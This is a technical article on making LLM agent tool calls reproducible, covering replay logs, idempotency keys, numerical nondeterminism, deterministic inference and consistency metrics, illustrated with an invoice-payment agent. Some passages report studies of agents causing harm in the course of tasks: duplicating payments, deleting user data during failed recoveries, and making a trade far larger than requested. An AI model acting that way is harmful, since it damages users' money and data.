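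In warehouse inspection, one of the 11 fields, the compiled workflow scored exactly 50% with each of the three models, while the strongest model scored 80% when it followed the original text. This pattern suggests an error in compiling the workflow, although the scores alone can't prove it. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the weak results in this field to cases that require judgement. If that were the cause, the score should vary with the model's judgement, and the strongest model should not do so much better without the compiler.

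### What a replay log has to contain

Fixing the sequence in code makes future runs alike, while replay is used to examine a past run, for example to find out why an agent paid the wrong account. Sending the same prompts to the model again would not answer that question, because a hosted model may have changed since and its output can vary even at temperature zero. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. A replay therefore has to take from the log everything that could differ between runs.

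| What to record | Why the invoice run may need it |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | A new request may produce a different tool call |
| Each tool's arguments and result | The supplier may have changed banks since |
| Clock readings | The program may test whether the invoice is overdue |
| Random values | The program may generate a random reference for the bank |
| Versions of the code, prompts, schemas and model | Without them, nobody can tell what caused a difference |

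To reconstruct the run, a developer starts the same version of the agent's code with the original request. Whenever the code needs a model output, a tool result, the time or a random number, the replay software returns the value from the matching log entry, without running any model or tool. The rest of the code executes normally and takes the same path as before because it receives the same values. If no entry matches, the replay should stop with an error.

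*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for replaying a run reliably from its log. The code and configuration must be the same, the code must behave deterministically when it receives the same values, the log must contain every outside value that affects the run, and the replay must check that each recorded answer belongs to the current request. The replay then reproduces the messages, decisions and order of events, but not the timing, so a fault that appears only when the network is slow may not recur.

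In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the replay software looks up a model's recorded answer by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. Changing one word of the prompt changes the hash, so the old answer no longer matches. A strict mode also catches gaps in the log. For example, a step that reads the computer's clock directly passes in permissive mode but fails in strict mode, which identifies the event responsible.

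Recording a random-number generator's seed may not be enough to reproduce its values, because they also depend on when the program set the seed and how many numbers it had already drawn. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes rerunning archived agent code in AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps. In one condition, the experimenters reset the seed before every interaction, but they note that this doesn't show how the original system managed its generator.

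Another option is to record network traffic. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) places a proxy between the agent and the network. The proxy records all requests and responses, and later answers the same requests from the recording while the agent has no network access. In 250 replays of five workloads, the measured fidelity was 1.0, and the median step took 98.3% less time than in the original run. Developers don't have to mark each call in their code, but the proxy records only network traffic, so clock readings and random numbers inside the agent's own process need separate treatment.

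### What a perfect replay score measures

A fidelity of 1.0 shows that the recording was complete and that the software matched requests to answers correctly. It doesn't measure how consistently the agent chooses its actions, because the model makes no choices during the replay.

*R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026) blurs this distinction. The paper presents R-LAM, a framework that checks an agent's actions against a schema and logs them. The main test was a five-step workflow that loads a medical dataset, computes statistics, standardizes the data, trains a classifier and evaluates it. Sureshkumar compared a fixed script, an agent without a log, and the same agent with R-LAM, repeating each experiment 5 to 10 times. All three reached an accuracy of 0.9877. On replay, R-LAM scored 1.0 and the agent without a log scored 0.

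R-LAM's replay returns the logged outputs without running any steps again, so it matches the original as long as the log is intact. The agent without a log had no outputs to return, so it was bound to score 0. The script also kept no log but scored 1.0, presumably because running it again gives the same result. However, the paper's definition of the score requires identical outputs without re-execution, so rerunning the script should not count.

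The results also list the agent without a log as producing different outputs on repeated runs. But it reached the same accuracy as the others, and Sureshkumar reports that both agents found the same correct sequence of five actions. The experiment shows that R-LAM can keep a complete log of a short workflow, but not that it makes an agent more consistent, because the unconstrained agent had no measured inconsistency to remove.

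### Changing one component

Developers often want to change something and keep the rest of a recorded run. They then need to know which recorded results are still valid. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, give each step v an identity:

> k(v) = h(specification of v, inputs of v, identities of the steps v depends on)

Here h is a hash function. If the identity matches a stored one, the system reuses the recorded result. If it differs, the system runs the step again, along with every step that depends on it. In the invoice workflow, new wording for the receipt changes only the identity of `send_receipt`, so the first three results come from the record. A change to `read_invoice` changes all four identities, so the system would run `pay` again. Rerunning a step that writes a document is harmless, but rerunning `pay` would pay the supplier twice.

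The identity also covers only declared inputs. If the supplier changes banks, `lookup_supplier` still receives the same supplier number, so its identity stays the same and the system reuses the old bank account unless the version of the supplier register is declared as an input.

Rosen and Rosen tested the method on a policy memo about remote medical care, with three runs per condition. When they changed an unrelated document about staff recruitment, their system left the memo untouched in every run. A model given the old memo and all the current documents rewrote the memo every time, and added recruitment material in two of the three runs. When the model was also given a description of the change, it added recruitment material in all three. This result nearly follows from the design, since only their system had the information that the memo didn't depend on recruitment.

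In their second, more informative test, they changed a criterion in an intermediate document. Every method carried the change into the final memo, but only the system with dependencies also kept the intermediate documents fully consistent with it. That system took 73.6 seconds, compared with 31.1 and 38.7 for the alternatives.

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) test repairs to an agent's code using what they call cut-point replay. The developer marks every point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route, and Chronicle records the input and output at each. To test a repair later, the developer selects which points run live with the new code, and the others return their recorded outputs.

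Suppose an agent paid 4,180 euros for the 418-euro invoice, and a developer has added a check on the amount to `pay`. The test works like this:

1. The recorded model output again requests a payment of 4,180 euros.
2. The new version of `pay` runs live, in a test environment, and rejects the amount.
3. The model's next call also runs live, because the recorded output responded to a successful payment and no longer fits.
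4. The test passes if `pay` blocked the payment.

A replay that returned the recorded output at every point would never run the new check. Chawla and Koul confirmed this on six recorded incidents, including a trade of about $190,000 when the user had asked for about $1,000. Cut-point tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code in all six, while tests that replayed everything failed on both.

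They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", to see whether the tests would detect them. Cut-point tests detected 51. Of the rest, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and 31 changed only details such as a status label. No undetected change let the recorded unsafe action through. The 110 changes show the limit of testing with one incident, because a check that stops 4,180 euros may still let 4,810 through.

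Full replay reproduced all six incidents identically in 20 repetitions, but the incidents used a simulated model that always gave the same answers. With a real model, anything after the cut could vary again. Chronicle raises an error if a replayed point occurs more or fewer times than in the recording, but it doesn't check the order of differently named points. A change that sent the receipt before the payment could therefore go unnoticed if both calls came from the record.

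### The same calls in a changed world

Even a perfect reconstruction describes only the recorded circumstances. *Proof of Execution* (2026) defines replay fidelity as consistency with the recorded context and does not claim that the outside world is still the same.

This matters most when someone runs the calls again on live systems. If the invoice program runs on Monday and again on Tuesday, the first three calls are identical, but Tuesday's payment gives the supplier 418 euros too much because Monday's already settled the debt. The bank returns payment number P-10 instead of P-9, but nothing in the arguments of the second `pay` call shows that it is a mistake. A test that compares only tool names and their order would pass.

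*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes live reruns, in which tools may return new results, from controlled replays with frozen tools. It recommends resetting the data between attempts when simulated tools can change it. A controlled replay also needs a rule for any calls the agent makes that aren't in the recording.

A single run can also produce a duplicate payment if the bank's reply is lost after the transfer and the runtime resends the request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) points out that such retries often happen in the software around the model and aren't visible to the model. A trace built from the model's calls could then contain only one payment when the bank has made two.

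The usual protection is the unique request number that Wei recommends, better known as an idempotency key:

```
pay(invoice_id="1043", account="A-5521", amount=418.00,
    currency="EUR", idempotency_key="payment-invoice-1043")
```

The bank stores the key with the result. When a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns P-9 again and transfers nothing. This works only if every attempt at the same payment uses the same key, so the runtime should create the key and save it before the first attempt. If the model generates a new key for each retry, the bank will treat each retry as a new payment.

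*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes to compute the key:

> k = hash(agent, type of action, arguments, time period)

A key built from the arguments and the time period can cause two errors. With one-hour periods, a payment attempted at 13:59 and retried at 14:01 gets two different keys, so the bank pays twice. Two genuine payments with identical arguments in the same hour get the same key, so the bank makes only one. A key based on the invoice number avoids both errors, though if an invoice is paid in instalments, the key also needs an instalment number.

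If the bank doesn't support idempotency keys, the runtime can check that the invoice is still unpaid before retrying. But if the first request is still in transit, the check correctly shows the invoice as unpaid, the runtime retries, and the bank pays twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* argues that checking alone can't guarantee a single payment without a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit.

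Preventing duplicates also doesn't establish whether the payment happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) deliberately crashed an agent's runtime during tool calls. In 200 cases, a system with keys, a ledger of actions and a procedure for checking the outcome with the target produced no repeated effects, while each simpler design produced 117. With the checking procedure turned off, the system still produced no duplicates, but it couldn't determine what had happened in any of 100 crashes that followed a completed action. For invoice 1043, the supplier would have the money but get no receipt.

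Keys don't help when the agent responds to a failure by doing something new. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded AppWorld runs in which a block of code had failed after some of its actions had taken effect. The agent's recovery caused lasting harm in 30 of the 143 cases with a clear outcome (an estimated 24.6% after weighting the sample). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an earlier effect. In the others, the agent deleted user data or took a wrong action it hadn't taken before, such as ordering the wrong product. A search for repeated calls found only 41% of all the harm.

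## Why the same request produces different tool calls

An agent that chooses its own tool calls can vary both their sequence and the values it supplies, even if the request, the model and the tools seem unchanged. If a program fixes the sequence, the model can vary only the values. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the causes of this variation into layers, including random sampling, the arithmetic on the server, and changes in what the model reads. A setting that removes one cause leaves the others in place.

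### Sampling, temperature and seeds

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature. Suppose that, after reading invoice 1043, the model gives a score of 2 to the token that begins `lookup_supplier` and a score of 1 to the token that begins `check_duplicate`, and that all other tokens are negligible. The temperature then determines how often two independent runs choose the same tool:

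| Temperature | `lookup_supplier` | `check_duplicate` | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 79% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the engine skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score.

A seed can make the draw repeatable at other temperatures. Most modern engines, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain, add a random number gᵢ to each score and pick the token with the largest total:

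> token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T · gᵢ

The seed determines the random numbers gᵢ. If the scores are also the same, the engine picks the same token, so sampling at temperature 1 can be as repeatable as temperature 0. This works only if the engine ties the random numbers to the request. Otherwise, on a server that handles many requests at once, a request may receive different numbers when it moves to another slot in the queue.

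Both methods assume that the model computes the same scores each time. Often it doesn't.

### Rounding and other people's requests

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits:

> (1000 + 4) + 4  →  1000 + 4  →  1000
> 1000 + (4 + 4)  →  1000 + 8  →  1010

The formats used for language models are similarly coarse. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it rounds each small number away and the total stays at 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

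Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes varying outputs to changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. It rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because a graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads in parallel and adds up their results in whatever order they finish. The GPU programs (kernels) that compute a model's output normally add in a fixed order for a given input.

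*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. If the batch contains one request, the kernel splits the work between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four requests, each unit can handle whole requests, so the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two sums may differ in their last digits.

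The server would produce the same outputs if it received the same requests in the same batches, but a customer controls only their own request. The clerk's instruction to pay invoice 1043 may share a batch with three other requests on Monday and thirty on Tuesday, and this can change the scores even though no information passes between customers. In some models, each token passes through only a few of many specialized subnetworks. Karvonen and colleagues note that limits on each subnetwork's capacity can also make a token's route depend on the rest of the batch.

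Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. This produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

### From a near-tie to a different payment

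A rounding difference changes the output at temperature zero only if it changes which token has the highest score. Suppose the supplier register lists two accounts, A-5521 and B-7710, without saying which to use. The model gives `A` a score of 9.31 and `B` a score of 9.30, or probabilities of 50.25% and 49.75%. In a batch of another size, rounding reverses the two scores. The model then completes whichever account number it has begun:

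```
run 1   pay              account=A-5521, amount=418.00, ...
                         → payment_id=P-9
        send_receipt     to=C-12, payment_id=P-9
                         → status=sent

run 2   pay              account=B-7710, amount=418.00, ...
                         → error=account_closed
        lookup_supplier  supplier_id=S-77
                         → ...
```

The numerical cause changed one token. The bank then returned different results, so the model had different text to work from and chose a different next call.

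Yuan and colleagues recorded a flip of this kind. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, after the same preceding text, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two words' log-probabilities had changed by only about 0.125.

At temperature zero, a small shift in probabilities can completely change which account the agent picks. In the invoice example, a shift of half a percentage point changes the choice from always A-5521 to always B-7710. With random sampling, the same shift would barely change how often the agent picks each account, although two runs would already disagree about half the time.

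### How large the numerical effects are

To measure the effect of hardware and precision, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, generates long reasoning before its answer. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 (a 16-bit format that rounds more finely than BF16) and zero in FP32. In BF16, the length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

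The AIME set has 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. FP32 reduced this to 0.12, because finer rounding makes flips rarer. Models that answered without long reasoning also varied much less. An agent that reasons for thousands of tokens before each call is therefore more exposed to this variation than one that writes the call immediately.

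Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities instead of comparing text. They ran each prompt 50 times in batches with varying other prompts, using four models and four types of processor, and compared the probabilities up to the first point where any run diverged. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Results were similar across models and processors, and larger batches increased the variation.

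The softmax formula explains this pattern. With two candidate tokens at a temperature of 1, a small change in the score of one changes its probability by

> Δp ≈ p · (1 − p) · Δz

If the score rises by 0.1, a 50% probability becomes 52.5%, while a 99% probability becomes only 99.1%. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability.

About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01%. This offers limited reassurance because the recordings covered the ten most likely tokens at each step, and most of those had probabilities near zero, so the model was unlikely to choose them. The tests also used only BF16, single GPUs and English exam questions.

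Most tokens in a tool call, such as brackets and field names, are nearly certain. The risk of a different call is concentrated in the few tokens that select a tool or a value. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run could indicate how sensitive an output is to numerical variation. For the invoice agent, a developer could record these probabilities and flag any payment where the second most likely account was nearly as probable as the chosen one.

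A schema mask can create such near-ties. For the invoice in pounds, the mask removes `GBP`, which is by far the most likely value. If `EUR` and `USD` are then nearly tied, rounding can determine which one the model outputs.

### Changed models, prompts and tools

Even with exact arithmetic, two runs can differ if their inputs differ. The model's input includes the system instructions, the tool descriptions, any retrieved documents and the earlier tool results, as well as the clerk's request. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that the model processes both tool definitions and user text as tokens. Adding `check_duplicate` to the invoice agent's tools, or today's date to its instructions, therefore changes the input for every request, including those that never use the tool.

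Tool results can change as well, and Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed can't keep a database row fixed or prevent a timeout.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers may also silently replace the model behind a name with a newer version. The same open model can behave differently depending on who runs it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies that offer Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on coarse statistics of its tool calls. They also cite a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, which led to syntax errors in code and stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers.

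Across 15,120 comparisons, Zhou found a 5.8-fold spread in reproducibility among nine models from seven providers. The level of agreement measured with one model or provider therefore may not carry over to another.

### Agreement per token, per call and per run

Small differences accumulate over a long run. If two runs agree on each call with a probability of 99%, independently, they agree on all 20 calls with a probability of

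> 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

| Agreement on each call | All 4 calls agree | All 20 calls agree |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 35.8% |

Agreement is probably not independent from call to call, because some requests contain more close decisions than others. Suppose that nine requests in ten always produce the same calls, while the tenth agrees on 90% of calls. The average is still 99%, but the share of 20-call runs that agree throughout is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or about 91%. The per-call average is therefore not enough to calculate how often whole runs agree, and developers who need that figure should compare whole runs.

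The same problem affects a figure from Karvonen and colleagues, who wanted to test whether a provider runs the model it advertises. They found that more than 98% of tokens matched when a verifier recomputed the provider's output with the same seed. The verifier receives the complete output and, at each position, computes which token it would have chosen after the provider's preceding tokens. If its token 50 differs from the provider's, it still uses the provider's token 50 to check token 51, so one mismatch can't cause others.

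Agreement on 98% of tokens doesn't mean that 98% of runs agree, because in a real rerun nothing returns the model to the original output after a mismatch. If mismatches were independent, a 50-token call would be identical only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and a 300-token output about 0.2% of the time. These estimates are probably too low for tool calls, since mismatches are rare among predictable tokens such as field names. Per-token agreement is more useful for its original purpose of checking whether a model has been altered. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably tell from 300 tokens whether a provider had compressed the model to 4-bit numbers, and a company could run such a test on its own model.

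The Feynman answers show how quickly agreement can fall in a real rerun. Where the answers first diverged, 99.2% still agreed. But the most common complete answer made up only 7.8% of the total, so at most about 8% of pairs were identical throughout.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a busy server, and compared the outputs token by token. The outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens at the start. After the first mismatch, however, most matched for few if any tokens before the next mismatch.

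Comparing runs token by token is stricter than an agent needs. Two runs may word their reasoning differently and still make the same call, because the runtime passes on only the tool's name and arguments. A tool call also tends to be much shorter than an essay, so it may be complete before any two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Token-level measurements therefore show where runs can diverge, but not how often their tool calls differ.

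### Deterministic inference and its cost

The simplest way to remove batch effects is to process one request at a time, but this leaves most of the GPU's capacity unused. Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

The kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the size of the batch. Generating 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better attention kernel. Thinking Machines Lab reported a performance loss of about 20% for matrix multiplication, while Gond and colleagues measured up to 63% for the same kernels on the matrices of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

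The open-source engines vLLM and SGLang have both adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. In tests by Gond and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second. The mode applies to the whole batch, so one request that needs a deterministic answer slows the others too. With 11 ordinary requests, the server generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the rate fell to 415.

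Two newer systems avoid most of the special kernels. They rely on most ordinary kernels giving a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, checks tokens after generating them:

1. The engine generates a group of tokens with the normal, fast kernels.
2. It recomputes them together in a pass of fixed size, padded with dummy tokens if necessary.
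3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, and continues from there.

The engine releases only checked tokens, so an agent never acts on a token that the engine might later withdraw. A developer can turn on the check for individual requests. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. When every request needed determinism, it recomputed at most 11% of tokens, but it was 6% slower than SGLang's deterministic mode on one of the eight workloads, a set of ordinary chat conversations.

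CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, prevents the differences. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch to the same maximum size. It ties the random numbers to the request, so seeded sampling is repeatable too.

| Method | Measured speed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | 415 tokens per second with one deterministic request in 11 | 931 without determinism |
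| LLM-42 | 911 tokens per second in the same test | 931 without determinism |
| CoRun | 32.6 ms to generate one token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 ms without determinism, 88.4 ms with batch-invariant kernels |

CoRun processed 15% to 324% more than batch-invariant inference, depending on the model and workload. The developers tested their own systems on different models and hardware, so the results don't show which of the two is faster.

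CoRun's guarantee also applies only if the model, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work between GPUs stay the same. *EigenAI* (2026) illustrates the hardware condition. In 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs, a fingerprint of the prompt, scores and tokens matched every time. Between an H100 and an older A100, the scores differed by about one part in ten million, which would rarely change a token but is enough to change the fingerprint.

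Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, also addresses hardware differences. It stores the model's weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in FP32. This made flips much rarer on all the configurations they tested, but it does not guarantee identical outputs.

A company that runs its own model can choose among these methods, but a customer of a hosted service usually can't. OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a fingerprint that indicates changes to its system, but according to Joshi and colleagues, its 2024 documentation promised only "mostly consistent" results. Hydari and Iqbal write that a seed usually can't remove the effects of batching and numerical variation in hosted services.

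### How determinism and a plan gate interact

A plan gate limits which plans can run, but it doesn't determine which valid plan the model writes. Suppose the model writes a valid invoice plan with a duplicate check in 50% of attempts, a valid plan without one in 30%, and an invalid plan in 20%. If the gate rejects invalid plans and the model retries from the same prompt until one passes, 62.5% of accepted plans include the duplicate check and 37.5% don't. Two runs then use the same plan only 53% of the time, even though every accepted plan is valid. A policy rule requiring the duplicate check would exclude the second plan, so both runs would use the first.

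Such a difference may or may not matter. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose to compare only the properties that later steps use. For results y and y′, and a function π that extracts those properties, the results are equivalent if

> π(y) = π(y′)

For a payment, π might extract the invoice, account, amount and currency, and ignore the wording of the receipt. The system then checks whether these properties are acceptable before the result takes effect. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that another run may produce a different acceptable result, and suggest comparing several runs or adding human review where the stakes are high.

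Deterministic inference makes the model repeat its output for an identical input, even when that output is bad. A retry after a failed validation therefore needs an error message added to the input or a new seed. If a plan passes validation but pays the wrong account, the model will produce it again for the same input until someone fixes the fault.

Bitwise determinism also doesn't guarantee that similar inputs produce similar plans. "Pay invoice 1043" and "Please settle invoice 1043" mean the same thing but consist of different tokens. One may produce a plan that includes a check for duplicate payments while the other produces a plan without it, and the agent will repeat each plan exactly whenever it receives the same wording. Identical plans for identical requests can therefore make the agent seem more consistent across users than it is.

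### The case against forced determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference is the wrong goal because a language model represents a distribution of possible outputs, and a single repeatable output hides it. In the example with two supplier accounts, a deterministic agent at temperature zero might choose A-5521 in all 100 tests, and a tester would not see that the model's probabilities were split almost evenly between the accounts. If the tester drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 instead, the chance that all ten would name A-5521 is about 0.1%. Seeing both accounts in the samples would show the tester that the agent lacks the information to choose one and should ask the clerk.

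A test that always takes the most likely output may also never show rare failures, such as a harmful plan that the model writes in 1% of samples. Joshi and colleagues add that determinism helps an attacker, because an exploit that works once will work again on the same input. They prefer two weaker kinds of stability. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different outputs stay the same across repeated sets of runs. Semantic stability means outputs may differ in wording but not in meaning or in whether they follow the rules.

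This is a strong case against judging an agent by one output per request, but a weaker one against deterministic inference itself. SGLang and CoRun both support seeded sampling, so a tester can draw 100 different outputs with 100 seeds and then reproduce any of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues also report that models that seem reliable on standard prompts often fail when someone rewords them. A tester can find these failures with a deterministic model too by trying many wordings.

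Repeated sampling is fairly safe for an agent with a plan gate because no tool runs while the model is planning. The company could request five plans for invoice 1043 and refer the case to a clerk if the plans contain different account numbers. This takes five planning calls instead of one and catches only errors that do not appear in all five plans. If the invoice contains a convincing but fraudulent account number, all five plans may use it.

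## How far tool-call sequences repeat, and what agreement hides

Several researchers have given agents the same request repeatedly and compared the tool calls. The agreement rates they report range from 20% to 100%, depending on the model, the task, which parts of a run they compared, and how they counted matches. An agent with 100% agreement may still have made the same mistake in every run.

### Five levels of comparison

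Suppose the invoice agent also has the `check_duplicate` tool, and a tester runs it three times on invoice 1043:

```
run 1   read_invoice, check_duplicate, lookup_supplier, pay, send_receipt
run 2   read_invoice, lookup_supplier, check_duplicate, pay, send_receipt
run 3   read_invoice, lookup_supplier, pay, send_receipt
```

Every run pays 418 euros to account A-5521 and ends with the answer "paid". Whether the runs agree depends on the level of comparison. *Replayable Financial Agents*, in which Khatchadourian describes a test harness for agents in finance, distinguishes five:

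| Level | What the tester compares | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final answer | One run pays and another refers the invoice to a clerk |
| Set of tools | Which tools appear | Only one run checks for an earlier payment |
| Order of tools | Tool names in order, with repetitions | One run pays before it checks |
| Arguments | Tool names and arguments in order | Two runs pay different accounts |
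| Results | The same, plus what each tool returned | The register returns a new account for the same supplier |

All three runs reached the same decision. Runs 1 and 2 also used the same set of tools, but no two runs called tools in the same order.

Runs that match in their arguments at every step also match in tool order, and runs that match in tool order also match in the set of tools used. Agreement on the decision falls outside this ranking, because runs that call the same tools in the same order can still reach different decisions.

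A tester also has to decide which differences to ignore, such as the order of fields in a JSON object, which rarely matters, and which to count, such as a changed account number. Empty records need particular care because an empty list can mean either that the agent used no tool or that the recorder lost the calls. One model in Khatchadourian's tests never called a tool and scored 100% for both the set and the order of its calls.

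### Three ways to count

Unanimity is the share of cases in which all k runs match:

> U = (1 / |Q|) · Σ_q 1[x_q1 = x_q2 = … = x_qk]

Here Q is the set of cases, x is whatever the tester compares, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A unanimity of 84% means all runs agreed in 84% of cases, not that 84% of runs agreed.

The modal share is more lenient. For each case, it is the share of runs that gave the most common result:

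> A = max_v (number of runs with result v) / k

Sequence similarity also gives credit for partial matches. It uses the edit distance d, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of tool names into another. For two sequences s and s′,

> similarity = 1 − d(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

and the score for a case is the average over all pairs of runs.

The three invoice runs show how much the choice matters:

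| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Decision, unanimity | 1 |
| Set of tools, modal share | 0.67 |
| Order of tools, similarity | 0.73 |
| Order of tools, modal share | 0.33 |
| Order of tools, unanimity | 0 |

A similarity score can also penalize a minor difference more than a serious one. Runs 1 and 2 differ only in the order of two lookups, which is harmless, but they score 0.6 because moving a step counts as one deletion and one insertion. Runs 1 and 3 score 0.8, although run 3 makes a payment without checking for an earlier one.

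Unanimity falls as the number of runs rises. Suppose an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. The probability that all k runs agree is

> 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The agent is the same in both tests, but eight runs offer more chances to see the rarer answer. The expected modal share hardly changes, at about 91% and 90%. Unanimity rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both ran each case equally often.

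### Stable tools, changing arguments

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, producing 1,140 traces. Some tasks were precise, such as scheduling a 30-minute design review with Bob at a given time, and others were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the model. The temperature was 1, so ordinary sampling most likely caused most of that variation.

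Yagubyan measured the order of tools with the similarity formula and compared arguments step by step. At each step, argument consistency is the number of argument values the two calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. Two `pay` calls that differ only in the account share three of five distinct values, so they score 0.6.

The models tended to choose the same tools in the same order but fill in the arguments differently, with sequence similarity averaging 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Sequence similarity ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for the others. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so tests of an agent should examine its tool calls rather than its prose.

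Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% first did so within the first two steps. Yagubyan therefore suggests that a monitor could check only the first two calls against a reference run. But easy tasks averaged 1.9 calls and hard ones 3.0, so most calls were already among the first two. In the invoice agent's original four-step run, such a monitor would stop checking just before the payment.

Of the two scores, only sequence similarity predicted success. Model-task combinations with a similarity of at least 0.90 had 90.2% of runs correct, compared with 61.2% for the rest. The correlation with success was 0.32 for sequence similarity and 0.12 (not statistically significant) for argument consistency. Part of the link between similarity and success comes from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if it called every required tool. An agent that sometimes omits a required tool therefore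 lowers both its similarity and its success rate.

### Stable decisions, changing paths

*Replayable Financial Agents* (January 2026, since revised by Khatchadourian) also compares decisions, using 2,957 runs on two synthetic tasks with up to 50 cases each. In compliance triage, the agent investigates a transaction alert and then dismisses it, investigates further or escalates it. In DataOps, the agent decides whether to fix, escalate or quarantine a faulty record. Local models ran each case eight times and hosted models three times. The figures below are unanimity rates.

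| Model and task | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, DataOps | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, DataOps (25 cases) | 64% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On DataOps, Sonnet repeated its decision in 84% of cases but its tool order in only 26%. In three compliance cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

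One DataOps case concerned a negative trade price. Sonnet chose quarantine in all three runs, but it called the tool that alerts a human only in the first. A tester who compared only the decisions would record perfect agreement and miss the difference in tool calls.

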